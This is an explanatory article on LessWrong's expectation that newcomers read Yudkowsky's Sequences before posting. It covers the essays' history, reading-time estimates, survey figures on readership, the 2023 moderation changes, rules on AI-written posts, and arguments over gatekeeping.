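# "Read the Sequences": the reading expected of newcomers to online AI alignment discussion, and whom it keeps out

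## What are the Sequences, and what does "read the Sequences" ask of a newcomer?

LessWrong is a public internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded it in 2009 for people who had liked his blog essays on how to think more accurately. Members call these several hundred essays the Sequences. Since at least 2012, newcomers have been advised to read them before saying much.

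Researchers also used LessWrong to discuss much of the early work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. So the forum's reading list became, in part, a reading list for the field.

LessWrong's interest in AI goes back to its founding. According to a footnote in the site's *New User's Guide*, Yudkowsky had an ulterior motive for starting a site about rationality (in LessWrong's usage, a way of reasoning that reaches true beliefs and good decisions more often). He hoped it would help people think about AI, at a time when most people found the idea of powerful and dangerous machines weird. Many members also wanted to improve the world as much as they could, and decided early that AI would matter enormously. The site's focus has since shifted toward AI. One commenter on the guide pointed out that newcomers will read there that the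 site is about rationality, then find that the latest posts are mostly about AI.

The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical alignment research, launched on 29 October 2018. Its developers explained its design in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. They tied the forum closely to LessWrong because established researchers needed room for specialist talk and newcomers needed somewhere to learn and prove themselves. Only approved members can post on the forum directly, about 50 to 100 people according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where the same page directs everyone else to start. A newcomer without a job or friends in the field therefore reaches the specialists through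 LessWrong and encounters its reading norms there.

### How the essays came about, and what is in them

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting for errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily, and the original Sequences came to roughly 700 posts. When he moved to LessWrong in 2009, the essays became the new site's first content (Ruben Bloom, *A Brief History of LessWrong*, 2019).

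The Sequences began as daily blog posts. Each one could rely on earlier posts and link to them, so the essays grew into what Rob Bensinger's announcement of *Rationality* (2015) describes as a looping web. Despite the name, the Sequences had no default reading order, which Bensinger lists among the most common complaints about them. A newcomer told to read them could reasonably have asked where to begin.

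The 2015 ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, was the fix. It contains 333 of the essays (the *New User's Guide* has about 400, which is too high for this edition), 58 of which had never belonged to a named sequence. The book sorts them into 26 sequences lettered A to Z, with new introductions by Bensinger, and a reader can go from front to back without following links. LessWrong's listing of the contents groups the 26 into six books:

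| Book | What its sequences are about |
| --- | --- |
| I. Map and Territory | Common biases, beliefs that predict nothing, what counts as evidence |
| II. How to Actually Change Your Mind | Excuses, politics, rationalization, giving up a belief |
| III. The Machine in the Ghost | Evolution, purposes, how words mislead |
| IV. Mere Reality | Reductionism, consciousness, quantum physics, scientific method |
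| V. Mere Goodness | Human preferences, theory of value, putting numbers on doing good |
| VI. Becoming Stronger | Yudkowsky's own past mistakes, hard problems, building a community |

None of the 26 sequences is about alignment techniques, because Yudkowsky finished the essays in 2009, before the methods that alignment researchers now apply to large neural networks existed. AI is a recurring theme, though, and LessWrong's moderators consider the essays highly relevant to AI questions. A reader learns a way of arguing and some reasons to expect that giving a machine the right goals will be hard, but not how to train or test a model.

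The *New User's Guide* names a few ideas that members expect each other to know, and these are fairly typical of the material. "Making beliefs pay rent" means holding only beliefs that help predict what you will observe. "Adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers" means that animals do not pursue offspring as a goal, even though natural selection favored ancestors who left more of them. Instead, animals carry out habits that used to lead to offspring, such as eating sugar, even when those habits no longer help. Alignment researchers similarly argue that an AI system trained to score well on some measure may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with a good score.

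"Conservation of expected evidence" is a piece of probability theory. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E).

Your current confidence in a belief must equal the average of the confidence levels you might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a programmer is 70% sure that some code has a bug, thinks a test has a 60% chance of failing, and would be 90% sure of the bug if it did. Then 0.7 = 0.9 × 0.6 + x × 0.4, which gives x = 0.4, so if the test passes, the programmer should be only 40% sure of the bug. Someone who would take either result as confirmation is making a mistake, and can know this before running the test.

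Any statistician will recognize this as the law of total probability, but probably few would recognize its name in the Sequences. In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky estimated that the Sequences were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that a determined reader could find elsewhere, and 15% original. He also counted the selection and the way the parts fit together as original work. By his estimate, a well-read outsider may already know most of the content but hardly any of the labels.

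One reader commented on Bensinger's announcement of the new edition that they had considered buying copies for other people but decided it would accomplish nothing. The reader said that probability distributions appear about 15% of the way in without explanation, and that the essays use religion as a stock example of error so often that a relative from a devout family could not safely be seen with the book. Bensinger agreed about the jargon, but replied that the religion example is so embedded in the Sequences that removing it would mean writing an entirely new book.

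### A recommendation, an expectation or a condition

People who say "read the Sequences" may mean it as anything from a suggestion to a requirement, and a newcomer who misjudges how firmly they mean it will either read far more than necessary or have a post turned down.

Sometimes "read the Sequences" is only a recommendation. In the *New User's Guide*, which was online by 18 May 2023, LessWrong's lead moderator strongly encourages people to read the Sequences and suggests starting with the Highlights, a selection of 50 essays. He also reassures them that nobody has to know every idea discussed on the site. Still, advice from the people who run a site can be hard to tell from a test. One commenter said that an earlier draft of the guide had read like instructions for auditioning for a prestigious club, but thought the final version was much better.

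An expectation is stronger, because other members act on it. A newcomer guide that LessWrong (2015) hosted on its old wiki advised new users to expect to do some learning before others would accept them, and warned that anyone unfamiliar with cognitive biases and logical fallacies would quickly look irrational. On 4 April 2023 the moderator Raemon stated outright in LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that participants are "expected to have absorbed" the principles in the Sequences, though Raemon allowed that in some conversations people can pick up the norms as they go. The penalty for not learning them is mostly social, with members voting a newcomer's comments down or not answering them.

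In its strongest form, the instruction is a condition for being published at all. In the comments under Raemon's post, a moderator shared a draft FAQ for people whose submissions the team had rejected. The first reason it listed was failing to acknowledge or build on standard responses and objections that are well known on LessWrong, followed by a reminder that the core readings are long. The draft was written quickly, and it is better evidence of what the moderators had in mind in April 2023 than of what rejected users later received. But LessWrong's commenting guidelines also let moderators reject content that seems to make reasoning mistakes covered in the Sequences.

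Even this condition applies to what a newcomer writes, and nobody checks what the newcomer has read. The moderators in the 2023 thread also accepted "lurking a lot", or following the forum for a long time without posting, as a way to absorb the concepts. Someone who learned probability from a textbook can avoid the mistakes in question without opening the Sequences. But the part about standard responses is harder to satisfy from outside, because no textbook records which arguments LessWrong members have already had, and a newcomer from a university department can learn them only by reading the forum.

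### The 2012 argument over growth

A decade before the moderators drafted any of this, members were arguing about how much to ask of newcomers. On 17 August 2012 a member, John Maxwell, proposed new versions of the forum's home page, about page and FAQ. His about page introduced LessWrong largely through links to posts. A recent arrival objected, in a comment titled *About Us - Building Interest* (2012), that visitors open an about page to find out whether ten posts are worth reading, so they need to see the benefit before anyone asks them to do the reading. The commenter singled out the line that LessWrong "makes heavy use of previously introduced topics", which to a stranger means a large investment just to get started. Maxwell replied that people click on links that look interesting, and that he would not call that an investment.

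Two weeks later the worry was the opposite, that too many people would get in too easily. The terms "eternal September" and "endless September" come from the college freshmen who used to upset the manners of online groups each autumn. In an endless September, newcomers never stop coming and the old culture does not recover. On 2 September 2012 a member called Epiphany opened a thread on how to prevent this at LessWrong, and followed it that month with *Call For Agreement* (2012).

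Epiphany's case rested on growth figures. The forum had gained over 13,000 registered members in under three years and was adding about 300 a month, while perhaps 600 to 1,000 people actually posted. Epiphany argued that if newcomers arrived faster than old members could show them how things were done, they would mostly talk to one another, and their habits would become the majority's. Luke Muehlhauser, who had the final say on whether Epiphany could build a remedy, thought downvoting already protected the site. Epiphany answered that newcomers vote too, so once they were the majority they would vote down the old members' comments. The proposed remedy included a second discussion area, where newcomers could learn without overwhelming the first.

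Many members said they were tired of threads about the forum itself. Epiphany ran a poll on the question anyway on 8 December, and it drew 262 comments, according to LessWrong's 2012 archive.

Epiphany worried that newcomers would overwhelm LessWrong, but a commenter in the *Call For Agreement* thread thought the site was more likely to become an echo chamber. The commenter said newcomers already faced a steep learning curve before they were accepted, summed up as "read the Sequences!", and that it would make more sense to lower the barriers than to add to them.

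Both sides were worried about something real, and three terms help distinguish their concerns. The reading burden is the time a newcomer must spend on background reading before others treat their contributions as informed. The 2015 newcomer guide put the Sequences at around 80 hours. A filter is a hurdle that suitable people pass more often than unsuitable ones. Gatekeeping is control by existing members over who may take part, and the term is neutral here, since journal editors and admissions offices do it too. A reading burden can exist without gatekeeping if people simply can't follow the conversation without the reading. It can also fail to be a filter if the people who finish the reading are no better suited than those who give up.

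A rule can be a good filter and still keep out many of the people a forum wants. Suppose a thousand people arrive, 100 of whom would contribute well, and members insist that everyone read the Sequences first. Half of the 100 do it, and so do a tenth of the other 900. That leaves 140 people, 50 of them good contributors, so the share of good contributors has risen from 10% to about 36%. Anyone who remembers the forum before the rule will notice the improvement, but nobody there will notice the loss of the 50 other people who would have contributed well.

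How much that loss matters depends on who the 50 are. If they are a random half of the 100, the forum is smaller than it could be but otherwise much the same. If they are mostly people with established careers in other fields, who had the knowledge but not the 80 hours, the forum has lost most of what people in those fields could have contributed, and the 36% still looks as good as before. Epiphany's registration figures couldn't show which is true, because they counted the people who signed up and not those who looked at the reading and left.

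## How much is a newcomer expected to read, and how many members have read it?

LessWrong's moderators put the core readings at "over half a million words" in the draft FAQ for rejected users. This is the closest thing to an official total. The figure is loose, but it is consistent with the 2015 book, whose 333 essays would total 500,000 to 600,000 words if they averaged 1,500 to 1,800 words each.

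Adults typically read English prose at around 240 words a minute. At that speed,

500,000 words ÷ 240 ≈ 2,083 minutes ≈ 35 hours

600,000 words ÷ 240 = 2,500 minutes ≈ 42 hours.

So reading the book takes roughly a full working week, without stopping to follow a link or work through an example. The 2015 newcomer guide gives a figure about twice as high, 80 hours. That figure may be based on the original run of roughly 700 posts, about twice as many as the book contains, or on a slower reading speed. Reading 600,000 words in 80 hours means 125 words a minute, which seems a reasonable pace for essays on quantum physics and probability. Thirty-five hours is probably close to the minimum, and a careful reader could easily need twice that.

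Few people would do this in a week. LessWrong users occasionally survey themselves, and the median respondent in *2022 Survey Results* spent 15 minutes a day on the site. Someone who spent all of that time on the book, and none on current discussions, would need about five months at ordinary reading speed. If the book took the guide's 80 hours, they would need more than ten months.

Yudkowsky estimates that 15% of the material is original. If that also holds for the word count, only five or six of the 35 to 42 hours of reading would be new to an outsider who already knew the rest, and they couldn't tell in advance which ones.

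### The short version and the additions

The Highlights are much shorter. At average length, the fifty essays would total 75,000 to 90,000 words, or five to six hours of reading. They may run longer than average, since the LessWrong team chose them for their content, but a newcomer could still finish them in a weekend.

Members also recommend works outside the Sequences. The best known is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan-fiction novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Another is the Codex, a collection of essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, who also ran several of the early user surveys. In *2012 Survey Results*, Alexander told the 18.5% of respondents who had never read the novel that it was really good and gave them the link. Both works are part of what regular members have in common, though newcomers can post without having read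 either.

The novel has reached more people than the Sequences have. In *2014 Survey Results*, 59.7% of respondents had read all of the novel that existed at the time, while 28.4% had read all or almost all of the Sequences. In the 2022 survey, the novel was also the most common way respondents had found the site, at 28.8%. Some members who never finished the Sequences therefore met many of the same ideas in the novel, so a newcomer who has read neither is further behind than the figures for the Sequences alone suggest.

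### The reading for people who want to write about AI

None of the hours so far go to AI in particular. In the April 2023 thread about new users, a moderator said that posts about AI would face a higher standard than other posts, simply because there were so many of them, and named some texts to read first:

- Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, as a primer on why people worry about machines much more intelligent than humans.
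- The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. A very capable machine would not necessarily want anything humans consider sensible.
- Instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means to them. More resources help with most goals, and so does not getting switched off.
- Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, and a response to it by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

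The moderator also pointed to a thread for basic questions and to an online FAQ. A reader could probably read the named texts in an afternoon. Pairing Yudkowsky with Christiano is useful because it shows a newcomer two people who take the danger seriously but disagree about how hard the problem is.

In the same thread, a moderator recommended more reading for people whose AI posts had already fallen short. The moderator suggested they read about 16 hours of background material, then set aside about 4 hours to think, find one sub-question they couldn't answer, make some progress on it, and write up the result as a post. The moderator had some material in mind but had not yet compiled it into a reading list.

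At 240 words a minute, 16 hours is enough to read about 230,000 words, less than half of the book. Someone could instead read the Highlights in five or six hours and have ten left for AI. Even the full 20 hours is therefore well below what the Sequences would take, although the advice is for someone who has already failed once. The moderator meant it to be enough work for a moderator to judge, from the resulting post, whether the person was likely to be spending their time well, and did not claim that it would make anyone a researcher.

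The two standards are hard to reconcile if both are about hours. A newcomer who reads that participants must have absorbed the Sequences may plan for 40 to 80 hours, while one who reads further down the same page may plan for 20. According to Raemon's post, the moderators were still deciding how familiar with existing AI discussion a commenter should be, and which concepts from the Sequences people need. Raemon also admitted in the post that the site's "basics" were poorly indexed. Raemon told newcomers that they could skip around in the Sequences and read whichever posts looked fun.

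### How much members have read

Most of the surveys since 2011 have included a question about how much of the Sequences each respondent has read, which gives some idea of how far members follow the advice. The table groups the answers and also shows the share of respondents who read the site without ever registering an account.

| Survey year | Took part | Never registered | Read none | Up to about 25% | About 50% or 75% | All or nearly all |
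| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1,090 | not asked | 8.2% | 37.1% | 30.8% | 23.2% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 34.4% | 10.3% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 25.9% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 35.1% | 9.8% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 54.4% | 15.1% | 33.7% | 27.9% | 23.3% |
| 2022 | 186 | 12.6% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| 2023 | 558 | 22.6% | 9.2% | 26.4% | 21.2% | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 279 | 16.5% | 9.6% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 41.1% |

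Some rows do not add up to 100%, because some people skipped the question and, from 2022 on, 3% to 5% chose a separate answer for having read the Highlights. Two figures differ from the ones Alexander published. *2011 Survey Results* gives 32.5% for the 234 people who had only glanced at the Sequences, but 234 out of 1,090 is 21.5%. The 2012 post gives 24.9% for the 306 people who had read all or nearly all of them, but its own counts give 25.9%.

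In every one of these years, most respondents had not finished the Sequences, even when the essays were recent. In 2011, 302 respondents had been around since the Overcoming Bias days, when Yudkowsky was still writing the essays, but only 253 respondents had read almost all of them. At least 49 of those early readers had therefore not read that much. A year later, 8.4% of respondents had never heard of the Sequences, and Alexander wrote a short note explaining the essays to them.

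If reading at least three quarters of the Sequences counts as having absorbed them, the share of respondents who qualify is higher, at 38.5% in 2011 and 55% in 2024.

The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* may provide newer figures. Its organizer, a member called Screwtape, planned to close it on 8 January 2026 and write up the answers later that month. In June 2026, *Surveys*, LessWrong's list of survey posts, still had the announcement but not its results.

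### Why the share went up

The share of respondents who said they had read all or almost all of the Sequences rose from 28% in 2014 to 41% in 2024, but their number fell from 427 to 111. The share rose because the number who answered the question and had not finished fell faster, from 1,050 to 159. The higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reading norm took hold.

A selection effect could make a survey overstate how many members have finished the Sequences. Suppose that 250 of a forum's 1,000 readers have finished them, and that 20% of those readers respond to the survey, compared with 10% of the other 750. The organizer receives 50 + 75 = 125 answers, and 40% of them come from people who have finished, although the true share is 25%.

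The "never registered" column suggests that something like this happened. People who never sign up are presumably less committed, and their share fell from about a third of respondents in 2012 and 2014 to an eighth in 2022. The 2016 survey also suggests this. Its organizers advertised it to people who had drifted away from LessWrong to blogs and other sites, and it drew by far the most responses. More than half of the respondents had no account, and the share who had finished the Sequences dropped to 23%. The three surveys with the highest shares of finishers also had the fewest unregistered readers.

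A commenter who analyzed the 2011 data found that respondents who had read more of the Sequences tended to have been in the community longer and to have more karma, the points members earn when others vote for what they write. More involved members are probably also more likely to answer surveys, and if so, a small survey will overstate how much the average reader has read.

Still, some of the rise could be real. The median respondent had been on the site for two years in 2012 and in the community for five in 2022, which left more time to finish the reading. The 2015 edition also gave readers an order to follow, although there is no sign in the 2016 survey that this helped. Some keen members also don't answer the surveys. Alexander wrote in 2012 that he knew people whose lives practically revolved around the community but who had never taken one.

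With 270 answers to the question in 2024, chance could move the result about six percentage points either way. The small changes between 2022 and 2024 are within that margin, but the rise of nearly 13 points since 2014 is too large to be chance alone. It could come from a change in who responded, from longer membership, or from both, and the published totals aren't detailed enough to tell which. The true share among all LessWrong readers is probably lower than 41%, and possibly much lower.

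### What this says about the norm

A defender of the norm could reply that these figures include many people who read the discussions without taking part. The norm applies to those who take part, and they may have done the reading.

In the published totals for 2014, 728 respondents had posted at least a comment and 427 had finished the Sequences. Even if everyone who had finished had also posted, the other 301 posters, or 41%, had not finished. The same calculation gives at least 45% in 2022 and at least 39% in 2024, after the moderators had announced their tougher line. The real figures are higher if anyone finished the Sequences and never posted, as some people surely did.

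Among survey respondents who post, at least two in five have not read what Raemon said participants should have absorbed. Most of them were probably never asked to, since nobody checks what a newcomer has read. The community seems fairly strict about certain errors but lax about the reading itself.

A newcomer has no easy way to know this, because the guide and the moderators' posts state the expectation, but the readership figures are in the middle of very long survey reports. A newcomer who takes the instruction literally will spend 40 hours or more reading before commenting, or will decide that it isn't worth it and leave. A more casual newcomer will post after reading a few essays and will often be fine. If so, conscientious newcomers bear more of the reading burden and are more likely to leave, though a forum would presumably want to keep them. Like Epiphany's registration figures, the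 surveys miss the people who left early.

### How the pile has grown

When Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in 2009, anyone who read them had read most of what the new forum was built on. Much more has been written around them since then, though the Sequences themselves are no longer than they were.

The number of research papers has grown most. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It put 2,328 under AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. This method will misplace some papers, but hardly enough to explain the rise. At an hour each, the 2,328 papers would take more than a year of full-time work to read, and that leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and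 everything on the forums.

People who survey the field also have trouble keeping up. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series, condenses every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter into a structured list of about 800 links. It is called shallow because the reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. A newcomer who spent half an hour on each link would need 400 hours, around ten times as long as the book takes.

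Some researchers have used a language model to do the reading. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a project prompted by trouble finding relevant papers and datasets through ordinary searches. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and summarized every paper that it confidently classified as AI safety.

Nobody expects a newcomer to read all of this literature, and working researchers read only the part that bears on their own problem. But newcomers now have to divide their reading time between it and the Sequences, which they did not in 2009. Someone with 40 hours can read Yudkowsky's book or, at an hour each, 40 recent papers on the problem they want to work on. For a machine-learning researcher who already knows some probability theory, the papers seem a better use of the time, unless the forum's members won't listen to anyone who hasn't read the book.

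## How is the expectation enforced, and how do its defenders justify it?

LessWrong's moderators must approve a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, so someone who hasn't read the book has to satisfy them before reaching the site's members. The moderators judge only the submission, and when they reject one, they often recommend reading as a remedy.

### The tightening of April 2023

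The current system dates from the spring of 2023, when AI was suddenly in the news and many people were arriving at LessWrong to discuss it. In the forum's April 2023 policy post, Raemon wrote that the newcomers seemed interested in AI but had no particular commitment to the forum's standards of argument. Some came after Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine to tell members that they were a doomsday cult. Raemon announced two immediate changes. Users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote, and new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. The voting rule addressed Epiphany's 2012 worry that newcomers would outvote old members.

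The moderators had not yet settled how strict to be. In *LW moderation* (2023), Ruben Bloom, a moderator who posts as Ruby, roughly rated contributions from level 0, for spam, to level 7, for the work of the best researchers. Until then the moderators had approved anything from level 2 up, meaning anything earnest or reasonably well written, and had often downvoted it themselves. Bloom expected the new bar to be between 2.5 and 4. A level 3 contribution doesn't seem badly wrong or confused, and a level 4 contribution doesn't ask beginners' questions. Bloom defined those as questions nobody would ask after reading *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI) and learning about the orthogonality thesis and similar basics. These are all AI topics, so even a bar of 4 would not mainly test knowledge of the Sequences.

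Bloom argued that the bar should depend on how many people turn up. Moderators make mistakes under any rule, and a stricter rule lets in less bad writing but also turns away more good writing. Suppose 10 good and 30 bad first submissions arrive each week, and a lenient rule passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. Readers see 9 good and 6 bad. If an influx raises the numbers to 20 good and 300 bad, the same rule passes 18 good and 60 bad. A strict rule that passes half of the good ones and 2% of the bad would let through 10 good and 6 bad. Readers would see almost the same mix as before the influx, but moderators would be turning away 10 good newcomers a week instead of one.

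This example depends on the new arrivals being worse on average. If the numbers had grown tenfold in the same proportions, the lenient rule would still have given readers 60% good submissions. Bloom suspected that the newcomers were worse, because people who found LessWrong while it was obscure had often come from related blogs or from AI research. That is plausible, though Bloom gave no measurements. Bloom also worried about the number of newcomers, since established members can teach only a limited number of beginners at once.

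### What happens to a first submission

LessWrong sends new members its *New User's Guide* as a private message. When they start writing, they see a shorter notice that compares a first post to a university application. A moderator then approves or rejects what they submit.

To reject something, the moderator ticks reasons on a list, and each tick sends the writer a ready-made explanation. Moderators often add a personal note or write one instead. Bloom published several of the explanations in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, and three of them are largely about reading:

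- The submission is low-quality or beginner-level writing about AI. The writer gets a link to introductory material.
- It doesn't address earlier discussion that much of LessWrong's audience already knows.
- It seems to be missing "some rationality basics", such as making predictions, defining terms clearly or putting numbers on uncertainty. The message concedes that this can be hard to judge.

The other reasons, which have less to do with reading, include an unclear introduction, muddled reasoning, needless offensiveness, and a blog post copied over with no thought for LessWrong's readers.

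The rejected text goes on a public page, without the writer's name but usually with the reason, so that anyone can check the moderators' decisions. A writer who disagrees can message the moderators, comment in an open thread or write a post about moderation, though a new writer's comment or post also needs a moderator's approval. According to the draft FAQ from April 2023, the team read most messages but would not necessarily reply, and had no time for a long exchange.

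Newcomers who pass the first review are limited to three comments a day and one post a week. Moderators monitor their next few submissions while members vote on them. Negative karma, or several downvoted submissions in a row, triggers another review, after which moderators can tighten the user's posting limits or ban them.

Other members may also answer a familiar argument with little more than a link. In the comments on LessWrong's policy post, one person defended this as a response to newcomers who say that a computer can do no harm because someone can unplug it. The commenter wrote that members had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on that argument, so it was understandable for them to ask the newcomer to read about it first. But a newcomer may learn less from links and downvotes than from a rejection. One person who had been through this told Bloom that a clear no would have been better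 than a slow death by downvotes, and that they could have contributed much more with some friendly advice.

Much of what the moderators reject would be unacceptable on any forum. A member who browsed the page in 2023 found an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night, and respected the moderators more as a result. The member also found a lot of fiction and beginners' questions, which would be fine once a month but too much every day.

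The closest thing to a published rejection rate is a moderator's estimate from that spring that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users were good enough. That works out to 75% to 82% rejected, excluding plain spam, which the moderators handle separately. The estimate was offhand, came from the first weeks of the new system, and didn't break down rejections by reason, so it doesn't show how many of the nine were rejected because the commenter hadn't done the reading.

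### The rules on AI-written text

Language models have since changed how the moderators spend their time. LessWrong's operator, the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, reported that new content more than tripled in 2025 and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. One moderator counted about a dozen posts a day that AI had obviously written, and estimated that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes a day, or 25 to 75 seconds each. A dozen a day would be 336 over the 28 days of February 2026, when the site accepted 507 posts by one member's count.

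*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed AI-assisted writing if users spent at least one minute reading and editing every 50 words, included nothing they hadn't verified, and avoided the stock style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the last condition had amounted to a ban on AI-written text. They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones.

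*New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* replaced the site's earlier policy on language models in 2026. Text that a language model wrote or heavily rewrote must now go in a labeled block that names the model. Software scores each post for AI-written text and rejects those above a threshold, including posts by established members. Writers may use a model for light editing, and for research if they put the results in their own words. Someone who isn't fluent in English can write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation. The rules are closer to a complete ban for first-time users, whose posts are unlikely to be approved if they consist mostly of labeled blocks.

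The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as the writer's testimony. Writers should be able to explain why they are so confident of a claim, and may not be able to if a model chose the words. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site with many of the same readers, took a milder approach in July 2026, when it began automatically labeling posts based on a detector's score.

These rules have nothing to do with the Sequences, but moderators recommend the reading here too. They send people whose posts look AI-written a standard message suggesting that they read the Highlights to catch up on the basics, then try a narrower topic. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member described taking a break from the suggested core reading to look through the rejected posts, and being surprised that moderators had turned down so many as AI-written. A newcomer can evidently spend a long time on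 the reading and still have to satisfy moderators that their post isn't AI-written.

AI-written text also makes it harder to tell from a submission whether a newcomer has done the reading. A language model can use a term like "conservation of expected evidence" as easily as a long-standing member can, so the right vocabulary is weaker evidence of study than it used to be.

### Two official tones

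Raemon's "expected to have absorbed" and the milder "strongly encourage" of the *New User's Guide* appeared only about six weeks apart. The wording probably differs because the audiences did. Raemon was announcing heavier moderation to a forum whose members feared a decline, while the guide was for newcomers the moderators hoped to welcome.

The guide also became gentler in revision. The draft, *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, said that a first post was more likely to be approved if its writer demonstrated an understanding of rationality fundamentals. The final version adds "Or at least don't do anything contravened by them," which is a much easier standard to meet. It also tells newcomers that missing an earlier discussion is no big deal, although the moderators may reject the post and point its writer to that discussion.

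The guide's author explained that advice on first posts is hard to write because the newcomers who need it least will worry about it most, while those who need it most will probably ignore it. When the moderators invited comments on the notice about university applications, one reader said it would make them put off posting for too long and throw away usable ideas. Another asked whether that was the intention. Raemon said it was something to avoid, since the people who read such messages most scrupulously may also be the most likely to write something good.

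Nobody checks whether newcomers have done the reading, so the softer wording describes that expectation more accurately. Raemon's wording, though, gave newcomers a better idea of their chances of having a comment accepted. They read in the guide that "in many ways, the bar isn't that high", but in the spring of 2023 the moderators were rejecting at least three in four new comments. Newcomers who had read the guide carefully presumably had a better than one-in-four chance, because they weren't typical of the people being rejected.

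### The case for keeping people out

The classic defense of exclusion is Yudkowsky's essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), written in LessWrong's first months. He describes a forum that has good conversation until someone joins who makes it worse. Members tolerate the newcomer because excluding anyone feels like censorship. The people who cared most about the conversation enjoy it less and leave, which lowers the average quality and gives the next-best members a reason to go. Yudkowsky thought good forums die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves, and he urged members to downvote more. Raemon and the guide's author still call LessWrong a well-kept garden.

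Most people who have spent years on the internet can probably think of a forum that went this way. But Yudkowsky was arguing from experience and didn't compare strict forums with lenient ones. Such experience is also likely to be lopsided, since people remember a forum that bad posters ruined but may never hear of one that faded because newcomers couldn't get started. And his argument is for excluding people who make the conversation worse, so it justifies a reading requirement only if those are the people who haven't done the reading.

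The defenders' strongest argument is the shortage of time. *LW moderation* points out that leaving bad posts to the voters doesn't save any labor, because a post at minus 20 has already wasted the time of everyone who voted it down. It takes less time for one moderator to stop it. However, a moderator who spends a minute on a post can see whether the opening is clear, but can hardly tell whether the writer has read 333 essays. The shortage of time is therefore a good reason to insist on short, plain first posts, but a weak argument for requiring the Sequences.

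A better argument for required reading is that newcomers keep making the same mistakes. In the comments on LessWrong's policy post, a moderator drafted a list of common ones in posts about AI. Some newcomers propose an AI that doesn't do anything. The moderator answered that this is a very expensive rock, and that other people will still build AIs that act. Others propose giving the AI a helpful-sounding instruction in plain English. The moderator replied that such an instruction relies on many unstated assumptions and that nobody knew how to point an AI at any goal, but noted that at least one alignment researcher partly disagreed with the second claim.

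Anyone would tire of answering these points for every new arrival, but expecting newcomers to read half a million words on reasoning seems out of proportion to the problem. The moderator's answers are only a few lines long, and the fuller ones are in texts about AI. Bloom had considered rejecting nearly all beginners' material about AI, then decided that shutting beginners out completely didn't feel right. Bloom's alternatives were special threads for introductory questions, a tag for posts that welcome beginners, and perhaps a wiki of arguments.

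A defender could reply that an FAQ only answers stock objections, whereas people who have learned to reason well will make fewer bad arguments of any kind. That would be a real advantage of the Sequences, if reading them has that effect. LessWrong's operator considers it hard to establish whether even the site as a whole makes its readers think better. It cites readers who say the site helped them and, as indirect evidence, members' early interest in things that turned out to matter, such as deep learning and the COVID pandemic. That interest could equally reflect the kind of people who join.

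### Is LessWrong like a university?

Raemon compared LessWrong to a university, where undergraduates learn, and graduate students and professors do new research. Raemon argued that this depends on some barrier to entry, and that getting in takes some combination of intelligence, conscientiousness and other qualities. The draft FAQ used the same comparison to answer complaints about censorship, saying that nobody is entitled to walk into a university and demand that it host the conversation they want. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2009 that academics can regard censorship as a grave sin because high fees and professors' power over grades already protect their discussions.

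This is a fair defense of the right to exclude people, but universities also teach the people they admit. Applicants have usually been taught what they need at school, while LessWrong's newcomers have to teach themselves before they post. They do get open threads, local meetups and a reason for each rejection, but the moderators admit in their notice for first-time writers that they don't have the capacity to guide each person. A member later quoted the moderators' working principles, which included that new users are mostly not owed explanations and that feedback sometimes helps a bit but usually doesn't.

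LessWrong does well on openness because it puts rejected submissions online for the public to check, which universities don't normally do with applications. Its requirements are vaguer than a university's, though. An applicant can look up the grades a university wants, but someone whose post is "missing some rationality basics" has to work out which basics the moderator meant.

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post and comment, including a professor's. Universities recognize one another's degrees, but none of the moderators' published criteria let a research record substitute for knowledge of the forum's earlier discussions. This helps talented people without qualifications, who get the same hearing as everyone else, but it makes experts start again as beginners.

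A journal is a closer match, and the moderators have used that comparison too. Editors expect authors to know the earlier work, and they reject many submissions quickly without teaching anyone. But an author can usually send a rejected paper to another journal. In *Issue with AI alignment*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023, a newcomer whom LessWrong had turned away wrote that a personal blog would have been no substitute, because they were posting to get feedback. They also wondered how many others had had the same experience.

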